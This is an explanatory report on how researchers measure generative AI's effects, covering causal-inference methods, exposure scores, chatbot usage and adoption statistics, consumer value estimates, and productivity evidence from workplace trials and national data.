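# The measured effects of generative AI on work, education, information and daily life

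## How researchers separate AI's effects from other changes

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, sound or video in response to instructions. Most people know it through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since late 2022, economists, education researchers, political scientists and psychologists have tried to measure how it has changed jobs, schools, the supply of information and private life. Their results often conflict, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what they chose to compare.

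What a study measured depends partly on when its data were collected. A study with data from 2023 measured people typing questions into an early chatbot, while one from 2026 may be measuring software that works through a job largely by itself. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022. AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, came later. Programming agents appeared in 2024 and spread quickly in 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, dates most of their adoption there to March through October 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code that February, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), and OpenAI announced a rival in May in *Introducing Codex* (2025). By the end of July 2026, OpenAI counted more than a billion active users across its products,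 according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

### The missing comparison

Saying that AI eliminated a thousand jobs means that there would be a thousand more without it. Researchers use the term "counterfactual" for what would have happened to the same people or firms without generative AI. Nobody can observe this, and no country went through the years after 2022 with the same economy but no chatbots, so every estimate of AI's effect relies on a substitute for the counterfactual.

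ChatGPT's effects are also hard to isolate because other changes were under way when it was released in November 2022. US interest rates had been rising since March, technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were slowing down, and remote work had changed office jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) discusses two other possible influences: a 2022 US tax change that made firms spread their deductions for software development costs over several years, and the pandemic's damage to the schooling of people now entering work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds tariffs and some occupations' reliance on immigrant workers.

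These events affected some occupations more than others, which makes AI's effects harder to isolate. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly jobs that generative AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only two occupations that can be done from home in the fifth of the labour market least exposed to AI. If employment falls in office work, remote work and AI are both possible causes. For this reason, Goldschlag (2026) warns in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* against using such evidence to blame AI.

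Asking firms how AI has affected their hiring is of limited help. Brookings points out that attributing a hiring freeze to AI can reflect better on a chief executive than admitting to over-hiring after the pandemic. Even honest managers struggle to isolate AI's effect. Goldschlag notes that firms adopting AI often make other investments alongside it, and the longer they do so, the harder it becomes to tell which investment changed the headcount.

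### Letting chance decide

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which people or tasks get the AI. With enough participants, the two groups are similar in skill, ambition, employer and even traits that nobody thought to measure. Changes outside the trial, such as a rise in interest rates, affect both groups. Any difference between their results is therefore the effect of the AI plus some chance variation, whose likely size researchers can estimate statistically.

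Careful researchers compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, even if some people in the AI group never open the tool. Dropping the non-users would reintroduce selection bias, because the people left in the AI group would be those who chose to use the tool.

Randomised trials tend to be short and to cover one kind of work. Researchers cannot tell from a trial inside one company whether its competitors shrank, and they cannot randomly assign ChatGPT to national labour markets. To study effects on that scale, they have to find a comparison group in records of what happened without an experiment.

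### Subtracting one change from another

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in an affected group over the same period. In an invented economy, generative AI could do or speed up much of the work in one group of occupations (the exposed jobs) and hardly any in the other (the comparison jobs). Employment in each group stands at 100 in November 2022.

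| | November 2022 | November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Comparison jobs | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −9 |

If the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as the comparison jobs, they would have reached 104. They fell from 100 to 95, so the estimate is −9. Five of those nine jobs disappeared and employers never created the other four, so it would be wrong to say that AI destroyed nine jobs in every hundred.

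This method depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), which applies the method to firms' productivity, names two main threats to that assumption. The exposed firms may already have been on a different path, or another shock may have hit them at about the same time, such as the shift in demand for digital services after the pandemic.

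The estimate can also be wrong if AI affects the comparison group. Suppose that two of the four extra comparison jobs went to people who, without AI, would have worked in exposed jobs. Comparison jobs would then have grown only to 102 without AI, and the right answer would be −7. The subtraction counted those two workers twice, once as a loss in exposed jobs and once as a gain in comparison jobs.

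### When the gap was there before

An event study makes the same subtraction for each month or year before and after the change, which shows when a gap opened. The estimates from before the change also serve as a check, because they should be zero if the groups were moving in parallel, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. ChatGPT cannot have altered hiring in 2021, so a gap that was already widening or narrowing by then is a pre-trend. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes checking for pre-trends by eye and by statistical test as common practice.

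Suppose the event study for the invented economy shows that the exposed jobs lost 2 points a year against the comparison jobs in 2020, 2021 and 2022. If that drift had continued, the gap would have reached −6 by November 2025 even without AI, so only −3 of the original −9 could be attributed to AI. A drift of 3 points a year would account for the whole gap.

Even the −3 depends on a guess that the earlier drift would have continued. If the drift was the tail end of a pandemic hiring boom, it should have stopped once the exposed jobs returned to their pre-pandemic level, and subtracting all 6 points removes too much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues extend part of their data back to 2018 to find that level.

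An event study that finds no pre-trend is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the test can easily miss a real one when the data are noisy. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) shows that the final estimate can then be further from the truth than the hidden trend alone would make it. This happens because the early and late estimates are measured against the same baseline. If the baseline is November 2022 and employment in the exposed jobs was high that month by chance, the high baseline would hide an earlier decline and make the later one look steeper.

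*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes a test in which researchers must show that any difference in earlier trends is negligible, instead of merely failing to find one. When applied to data from a well-known 2004 study of policing and car theft, this stricter test cast doubt on effects that had passed the ordinary check.

### Who is in the data, and how much is luck

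A selection effect is a bias that arises because the people, firms or tasks observed differ from those that are missing. Selection effects are common in AI adoption, meaning actual use of AI by a person or firm. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns and face the fewest obstacles. If adopters then grow faster than other firms, they may have done so even without AI. Staffing problems can also cause adoption, because a firm that cannot find staff has a reason to buy AI. The same problems arise when studying individuals. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, has to separate AI's effects on jobs from the tendency of workers in already-changing jobs to start using it.

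Chance can also distort an estimate, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. If they could repeat a study many times and compute a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. Many people misread this as a 95% probability that the true effect lies inside the particular interval reported. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

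AI may have had an effect even when the interval includes zero. An estimate of −1 with an interval from −6 to +4 is compatible with either a serious loss or a decent gain. An estimate with a narrow interval can still be biased. Suppose the −9 in the invented economy had an interval from −13 to −5, entirely below zero. Removing the 6 points of earlier drift would shift the interval to between −7 and +1, and it should be wider still because the drift is itself an estimate.

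### Scoring jobs for exposure

The invented economy came with its jobs already sorted. Real ones do not, and the sorting most studies start from comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. The four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into the things people do in them. Human raters and the model GPT-4 then judged whether AI could cut the time for a task by at least half with no loss of quality. They sorted tasks into three classes:

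- E1, directly exposed: a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough.
- E2, exposed with added software: the chatbot alone falls short, but someone could build a tool on top of it that would reach the threshold.
- E0, not exposed: AI saves too little time, or makes the result worse.

An occupation's score is β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks in each class. Tasks central to the occupation count double. If a job has ten equally important tasks, two in E1 and four in E2, its β is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

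The share of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the half weight. Using it, Eloundou and colleagues found that about 19% of US workers had at least half of their tasks exposed. The share falls to 3% if only E1 counts and rises to 49% if E2 counts in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated the tasks again with seven newer models and concluded that no data can settle the right weight, because it reflects a choice about how much to count software that does not exist yet. They also point out that researchers in 2026 still use the 2023 scores, which describe chatbots from before coding agents. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that their raters, who knew AI well, mostly did not work in the occupations they were judging.

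AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it there. It does not distinguish a tool that helps a worker from one that replaces the worker. General paediatricians score 48%, but this does not mean that AI does half of their work. Exposure also depends on local conditions. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026), which covers automation of all kinds, found that 43% of its task ratings for low-income countries came out as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones.

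Adoption is also hard to measure directly. Records from one company's chatbot show real behaviour, but *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cautions against treating a platform's users as if they were the whole workforce. Lawyers who rely on a specialised legal service, for instance, do not appear in Claude's logs. Survey results depend on how the question is worded. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI "in the production of goods and services" and asked about any business function instead. Measured adoption rose from 10% to 17%, which Goldschlag attributes to the new wording.

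Studies that merge exposure scores with payroll records measure a different effect from those that link adoption surveys to tax records. Dividing the effect of exposure by the gap in AI adoption can sometimes convert the first into the second. If 60% of workers in the invented exposed jobs use AI and 15% in the comparison jobs do, the adoption gap is 45 points, and −9 divided by 0.45 implies a loss of 20 jobs per hundred where exposure led to use. This holds only if exposure affects employment solely through AI use. The method is also unreliable when the adoption gap is small. With a gap of 5 points, it implies an impossible loss of 180 jobs per hundred.

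### From time saved to jobs, learning and wellbeing

Self-reported time saved is the easiest effect to measure, but it relies on people guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. Task-level gains are improvements in the speed, quantity or quality of one piece of work. They are more reliable measures because researchers can time or grade the work, but they may not show up in finished output. A programmer may write code twice as fast but wait just as long for a colleague to review it, or may spend the saved time on something else.

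Higher output per hour does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. A team that produces 25% more per hour can make the same amount with 20% fewer hours. If lower prices lead customers to buy 25% more, the team's hours stay the same, and if sales rise further, the team has to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the result depends on how strongly demand responds. Pay can stay flat while employment changes, because employers are often slow to adjust wages. Pay can also change through bonuses, which records of base salaries leave out.

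Outside work, what studies measure is even less closely tied to the outcomes that matter. A pupil who finishes an essay faster with a chatbot has not necessarily learned more, and only a later test without the chatbot can show whether they have. A message may change the beliefs people report in a survey without changing how they vote. Selection effects are especially hard to rule out in studies of wellbeing, because people who already feel lonely may be the most likely to spend long periods talking to a chatbot.

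## What people use chatbots for, and how much

By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. They sent 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. These figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, based on the company's own records.

### Sorting messages that nobody reads

Chatterji and colleagues drew a random sample of the messages that adults sent from individual accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. No researcher read them. Software removed identifying details, and a language model then labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. The researchers prompted the model to label a message as work if it seemed "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses the same prompt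 and prints its two examples, "rewrite this HR complaint" for work and "does ice reduce pimples?" for non-work. Other prompts sorted the messages by topic, user intent and type of work activity.

The model had no information about the sender's job, so it would classify the pimple question as non-work even if a dermatologist had sent it. Homework also counts as non-work.

*How People Use ChatGPT* links messages to users' ages, which they had given to OpenAI, and to their genders, which the researchers guessed from first names. Because occupation and education were more sensitive, the researchers had no direct access to any individual's details and analysed them only in aggregate, inside a secure system called a data clean room. The paper reports nothing about groups of fewer than 100 users.

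David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the paper, says that human raters agreed with the model's labels more often than they agreed with each other. Results were more mixed in an unrelated study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026). On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its classifier scored 0.82 against human raters for purpose (work, coursework or personal) but only 0.55 for intent. When it labelled a conversation as self-expression, it was right about a third of the time. The split between work and private life is therefore more reliable than any figure for how often people express their feelings.

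### Mostly private, mostly practical

In June 2024, 53% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. Over the next year, work messages grew 3.4-fold and non-work messages grew eightfold, raising the non-work share to 73%. New users with different habits account for less than a third of the growth in non-work messages. The rest came from existing users who found more things to ask about.

Nearly 80% of messages fell under three topics. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and fitness plans, made up 28%. Writing made up another 28%, and more than half of that was editing or translating text the user supplied. Seeking information, the use most similar to a web search, made up 21%. Writing was the most common topic in work-related messages, at about 40%. Only 1.9% of all messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

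OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies just 4.2% of messages as programming. This is a poor measure of how much programmers use AI, because the sample leaves out specialised coding tools, which were spreading as technical help fell from 12% of messages to 5% within a year. By intent, 49% of messages were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing", where the user wants a piece of text, code or other output, and 11% were "expressing".

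Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages. The study excluded minors, so it probably understates how much people use chatbots for schoolwork. Roughly 80% of active users had typically male names in early 2023, but by July 2025, 52% of users with classifiable names had typically female names.

Use has broadened further since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 now send a larger share of messages in nearly every country, and that images and other media reached 7.8% of messages after a new image generator came out in April 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that new users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

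The split between work and personal use is quite different for other companies' chatbots. The Decoder reports the split for Claude from the March 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how Claude is used. For Google, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) classified almost 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*. The Google figures below cover the roughly 10 million from the Gemini app and AI Mode.

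| Product | Period | Work | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual accounts | June 2025 | 27% | 73% |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | 45% | 42% personal, 12% coursework |
| Gemini app and Google's AI Mode | April 2026 | 13.5% | 86.5% |

Much of this spread reflects who uses each product and how, so no single company's split shows what people in general use AI for. AI Mode is part of Google Search, so Google's figure includes questions that people would once have typed into a search box. Claude attracts programmers. In a survey of Claude users by Anthropic (2026), about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, against 4% of American workers, and only 12% of those whose answers could be matched to usage were women. The split also varies by day, with personal use of Claude's chat products rising from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

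### Why adoption rates disagree

Company logs cover only users, and someone with two accounts may appear twice. Researchers therefore have to survey people, including non-users, to measure what share of a population uses generative AI.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Deming reports that generative AI had reached 56% of this group within three years of ChatGPT's release, compared with 20% for the personal computer and 30% for the internet the same length of time after their introduction. The comparison somewhat favors chatbots, because early PC buyers had to pay for a machine, while most chatbot users already owned the phone or laptop they needed.

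The Pew Research Center's figure is much lower. In 2025, Pew found that 34% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. Pew counted anyone who had tried ChatGPT even once, which should make its figure higher than the other. But it also asked about only one product, included people over 64, and ran its survey earlier in a period of fast growth, all of which lower the figure.

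Adoption rates depend even more on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that nearly 40% of working-age adults used generative AI. Among people with jobs, 23% had used it for work in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. Any of these figures could be reported as the adoption rate, though the highest is about four times the lowest.

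Usage rates also depend on whether a survey counts workers or firms. Anthropic (2025) cites a figure of 40% for US employees using AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, while the Census Bureau's rate for firms was 17% even after it broadened its survey question. Both can be right, because most firms are tiny and the firm rate counts a bakery with three staff the same as a bank with 50,000. Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge, or not admit to it in surveys. Chatterji and colleagues warn of bias in self-reports for this kind of reason.

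Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) compares several surveys of individuals, which show that adoption has generally risen but that some recent measures of use at work have fallen.

Wealth explains much of the difference in chatbot use between countries. Iscenko and colleagues find that a country with 1% higher GDP per person has about 0.9% more use per person, after adjusting for how common Google's apps are there. The 20% of countries with the lowest adoption produce 2% of conversations. However, use in several middle-income countries in Latin America and the Middle East matches that in Western Europe.

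Rankings and growth rates don't show whether the gap in use between rich and poor countries is closing. For example, if use in a poor country triples from 1 person in 100 to 3, while use in a rich one grows by a quarter from 40 to 50, the poor country is growing much faster but the gap has widened from 39 people in 100 to 47. OpenAI says the gap is closing, but its evidence is that countries such as Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed its ranking of messages per person in the second quarter of 2026.

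### Assistance or automation

The Anthropic Economic Index also divides conversations by how much of the work the user hands over. Anthropic calls a conversation automated when Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. Automated conversations include one-off requests ("translate this document") and exchanges where the user only sends the result back for changes. Anthropic uses the term "augmentation" for conversations where people learn from Claude or work something out with it.

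In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations as augmented and 45% as automated. The previous report had automation ahead, 49% to 47%. Anthropic's March 2026 report found augmentation up slightly again, so the reports don't show a steady move towards replacing workers. Anthropic notes that it added file creation and persistent memory in the meantime, and product changes like these can shift the shares even if no one's job changes.

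Google reports far less automation than Anthropic. Iscenko and colleagues put it below 10% of conversations for non-routine mental work, such as testing a hypothesis or designing something, and above a quarter for routine mental work. Their definition is stricter because it requires the AI to carry out the core of a job task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. If someone asks for a draft letter and then rewrites half of it in a word processor, Anthropic counts the task as automated, while Google counts it as "partial drafting". Much of the disagreement between the companies therefore comes from their definitions. Axios' *Google* (2026) noted the difference in levels but described the companies' findings as pointing in a similar direction.

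Google also found that people used AI in 68% of occupations, but in the median occupation among these, they used it for only 21% of tasks. These figures measure how widely people used AI. Google's log doesn't record whether they kept the output, saved time, or did the rest of the job with a competitor's chatbot.

Chat logs also miss many of the whole tasks that people now delegate to AI. Anthropic found that when people produce a blog post in Claude's chat products, the median conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. According to Deming, use of OpenAI's Codex grew fivefold between January and June 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the regularly updated successor to the ChatGPT study, excludes Codex.

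### Time at home

Most chatbot use is private, which raises the question of whether it changes how people spend their time. The best evidence so far comes from Iscenko and colleagues, who sorted private conversations into the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which a random sample of Americans record what they did over 24 hours. They compared each category's share of conversations with its share of people's time.

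Education's share of US conversations is 5.8 times its share of Americans' time outside work and sleep. The ratio is almost three for shopping, more than seven for professional and personal care services, and almost 20 for dealings with government. For eating and drinking, it is one-eighteenth. Broadly, people ask about what they already spend time on, and ask most about paperwork, homework and purchases. Anthropic's hourly data also show household use. Recipe requests at 6 p.m. run at 2.3 times their average rate, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May.

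These usage figures don't measure time saved. Asking a chatbot about a parking fine takes a minute whether or not the answer shortens the dispute. Google's report emphasizes that around half of conversations on medical, legal, financial and government matters take place outside business hours. If the other half take place between nine and five on weekdays, which is only 40 of the week's 168 hours, people ask such questions at well above the week's average hourly rate while offices are open.

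To estimate the value of time chatbots save at home, Iscenko and colleagues had to assume the size of the saving, because no causal data exist. They start from the 17.8 hours a week that the average American spends on cooking, cleaning, shopping, childcare and similar work. A saving of 0.5% is a little over five minutes a week. At $12.02 an hour, the wage they use to price unpaid housework, that is worth $56 a year per person and $14.9 billion for all US adults. A saving of 5% is worth $149 billion. The report's summary also gives a figure of about $100 billion for half an hour a week, although the same wage and population yield only about $83 billion. The range is a reasonable estimate of what the time would be worth if chatbots saved it, but whether they do is still unknown, and the company that produced the estimate sells a chatbot.

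### What people would want in return for giving it up

Researchers can also ask users what a chatbot is worth to them. GDP counts what people pay, so a free chatbot adds little to it beyond advertising, however useful people find it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, writing in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, asked Americans to choose between keeping generative AI and giving it up for a month in return for money. The average user wanted $98 to give it up. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or around 0.3% of US GDP.

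A hypothetical example shows how such a total is calculated and how much it can depend on one answer. Five users say they would need at least $10, $20, $30, $40 and $400 to go without for a month. The average is $100, which gives an annual total of $96 billion for 80 million users. If the fifth person exaggerated and would actually accept $50, the average drops to $30 and the total falls by 70%, to $29 billion. Researchers usually offer different sums to different people and infer the average from how many accept, but the few who refuse every offer still strongly affect the result.

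The $98 figure also calls for caution because people who know they will never have to give up the chatbot can name any price. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and richer people demand more than poorer ones for the same inconvenience. Many respondents use AI in their jobs, so part of their $98 may already be counted in GDP as output or wages. The figure applies to losing all generative AI at once. Someone barred only from ChatGPT could switch to Gemini, so adding up separate valuations of each chatbot would count the same benefit several times.

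Iscenko and colleagues cite a later estimate by Nguyen and colleagues of about $172 billion for early 2026. The rise from $97 billion may reflect more users, better chatbots or a different survey, and it is impossible to tell which from the two totals alone. Users almost certainly get something worth having, since they keep coming back and ask more each month. The statistics miss a large part of this value in the same sense that they miss much of the value of tap water, which is also worth far more to people than they pay for it.

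## Productivity in customer support, offices and the wider economy

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of generative AI in a real workplace, uses data from before ChatGPT existed. It covers 5,172 support workers at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in late 2020 and early 2021. The software it describes is several generations old, though people often cite the study as recent evidence because the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2025.

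### Support workers who got help at different times

The support workers, most of them in the Philippines, used text chat to answer technical questions from small American businesses. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes. The assistant ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT family. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on past customer chats, marking those that top performers had handled. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

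The company could not give everyone the assistant at once because each worker first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers avoided training a whole team at the same time so that customers would not have to wait. The share of the average team with the assistant rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021. During that period, workers who did not yet have the assistant served as the comparison group for those in the same job and office who did.

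Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the assistant helped support workers resolve 0.3 more issues an hour, a gain of 15%. They used difference-in-differences and allowed for time in the job. Their event study shows the gain appearing in the first month of access and lasting until the data end. Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by those who never received it, but that gap exaggerates the effect because the first group was already resolving 2.0 an hour before the assistant arrived.

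The main weakness of the design is that managers chose who got the assistant first. If they favoured people who were about to improve anyway, the estimate is too high. In a small initial pilot, the company had assigned the assistant at random, and the 22 people who received it improved by a similar amount. However, the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared those 22 with other colleagues. When they used the date on which a worker's team first got access, instead of the worker's own date, the gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour. The assistant clearly helped, but the 15% figure is approximate.

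Most of the gain came from speed. Chats became almost four minutes shorter, and support workers handled more of them at once. On average, customers were about as satisfied as before.

The benefits went mainly to weaker and newer workers. Those in the lowest fifth by earlier performance resolved 36% more issues an hour. Those in the top fifth resolved no more than before, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. New recruits who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that recruits without it took eight to ten months to reach. A plausible explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, who gained little because they already had those habits. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of support workers followed 39% of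 the AI's suggestions and the strongest fifth followed 18%.

Software outages let the researchers check whether support workers had learned from the assistant or were merely copying its suggestions. During outages, workers without its suggestions still did better than they had before they first received it. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that workers had learned, although people who choose to follow advice closely may also learn quickly.

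Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a task-level gain. They had no data on wages or on how many people the company hired, so their result does not show whether the company later replaced experienced staff with cheaper recruits.

### An assistant for email, documents and meetings

Customer support suits AI unusually well, because the problems recur and the company records both the conversation and the outcome. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence and found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally smaller gains where researchers observed AI use without running an experiment. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, but most office jobs mix many kinds of task, and much of the work depends on other people.

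Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in office jobs. The assistant summarises email threads, drafts text and produces notes from video meetings. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which makes Copilot. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers, and a randomly chosen half received the assistant. Microsoft's software logged how long each person spent on email, documents and meetings for six months.

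Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, or 11%. That average includes workers who rarely used the tool and the one in ten who never did. For those who used it in at least half the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%. They calculated this by dividing the average effect by the share of workers who became regular users because they were given access, a little over a third. If occasional users also saved time, the 3.6-hour estimate is too high.

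Workers with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as before, so they do not seem to have saved time by neglecting their inboxes. Regular users also gained nearly four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour. Co-written documents were finished about 25% sooner, but the data on documents overall were too noisy to show a clear effect.

Time in meetings did not change, even though workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same experiment, found that equal numbers of firms saw significant rises and significant falls in meeting time. Dillon and colleagues think the results differed from those for email because workers can change how they handle their own inbox, but shortening a meeting takes agreement from everyone in it, and the median participant had only one close colleague with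 Copilot. The researchers found no larger changes in teams with more licences, although even in those teams only 37% of close colleagues had access on average.

The logs don't measure what the workers achieved, so they don't show whether an hour saved on email went into better work, more work or an earlier finish. The trial also ended before AI agents spread through offices. Still, it helps explain how workers can like these tools while national records, such as the Danish data on pay and hours, show hardly any change.

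### What executives have noticed

If AI saves workers much time, their employers' productivity, measured as sales per employee, should eventually rise. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, counting older machine learning and robots as well as text generation. Yet 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

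The survey offered five answers, from a large fall to a large rise. To get averages, the researchers counted each "small" effect as 2.5% and each "large" one as 7.5%. This gives a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years and an employment effect of about zero. The figures depend heavily on those assigned values. If an executive suspects a gain of 1%, it is counted as 2.5% if they answer "small" and as zero if they answer "no impact". A 1% gain would be hard to see among the ordinary ups and downs of a firm's sales, so many executives who answered "no impact" probably meant that they hadn't noticed any.

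The executives expected much more from the next three years:

| Average effect of AI on the firm | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, four countries | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Employment, four countries | about 0 | −0.7% |
| Employment, United States | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| Employment, Britain | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Employment, Australia | +0.32% | little change |

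If the firms are right, the four countries will have about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 than they would have without AI, not counting jobs at new companies. British firms expected about two-thirds of their reduction to come from hiring fewer people. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives have been good at forecasting their own firms' sales and staffing a year ahead, which is a good reason to take their predictions seriously. But it is harder to forecast the effects of a fast-changing technology over three years, and nobody yet has a track record of doing so.

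A second survey, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), suggests one reason for the small effects so far. The 734 executives who answered reported widespread but shallow adoption, which at most firms consisted mainly of paying for subscriptions. The researchers also found a gap between AI's apparent benefits and measured productivity, which they think reflects a delay before the benefits turn into revenue.

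### From hours saved to a national figure

Workers report larger effects than executives do. Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey of American workers asks AI users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without it. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the reported savings equalled 2.2% of all working hours by the second quarter of 2026, when 39% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week.

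To see what this implies, imagine 100 workers who each work 40 hours, or 4,000 hours in total. A saving of 2.2% is 88 hours, which is about two and a quarter hours for each of the 39 users. Without AI, the same work would have taken 4,088 hours. Output per hour is therefore 2.2% higher than it would have been, if several assumptions hold. Changing them changes the result considerably:

| Calculation | National gain | Main assumptions |
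|---|---|---|
| Take the survey answers at face value | 2.2% | Workers guess correctly, put all the saved time into more work, and save hours of average value |
| Allow for pay and for inputs other than labour | 1.7% | The ratio from an earlier estimate still applies |
| Count half the saved time as extra work | 0.9% | Workers spend the other half on breaks |

The middle row uses a ratio from the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), in which the same three economists used a standard model of the economy and wage data to convert a saving of 1.4% of hours into a productivity gain of 1.1%. In such models, output depends on buildings and equipment as well as labour, so making labour 1% more effective raises output by less than 1%. If AI users earn more than average, their hours count for more, which raises the result. Applying the same ratio to 2.2% gives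 1.7%.

The share in the last row is invented, because nobody knows how much of the saved time goes into work. The St. Louis Fed economists warn that workers may take the time saved as leisure on the job if their employers do not know they are using AI. This leisure makes people better off without adding to output.

Workers may also have overestimated the time they saved. They said that they used AI in 6.3% of all work hours, so a saving of 2.2% means that they got about 35% more done in each of those hours. That is more than the 15–30% gain that researchers usually measure in field experiments. Workers may use AI where it helps them most, but they may also forget to count the time they spend checking its answers.

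The total time saved has grown almost entirely because more workers use AI. In the FRED Blog's earliest figures, 28% of workers used AI and the saving was 1.6% of all work hours, or about 5.7% of the average user's hours. In 2026 the average user reports saving 5.6%, even though the models have improved greatly. Newer users may have jobs that AI helps less, which would hide improvements among earlier users.

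A gain of 1.7% is already more than some economists expected in a decade. Yotzov and colleagues cite the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the likely saving on each and estimated a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. They contrast this with Briggs and Kodnani's 2023 forecast of 1.5 percentage points *a year*. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, 1.7% is about half a point a year. If Acemoglu's ceiling is roughly right, most of the hours that workers say they save do not lead to more output.

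### What the national statistics show

US productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT appeared. Quality Digest cites growth of 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, against 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019. The difference of about 0.7 percentage points is large enough to contain the effect that the surveys imply. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a Stanford researcher's view that the long-awaited payoff had arrived. The argument relies on the "J-curve", in which productivity first dips while firms spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, then climbs.

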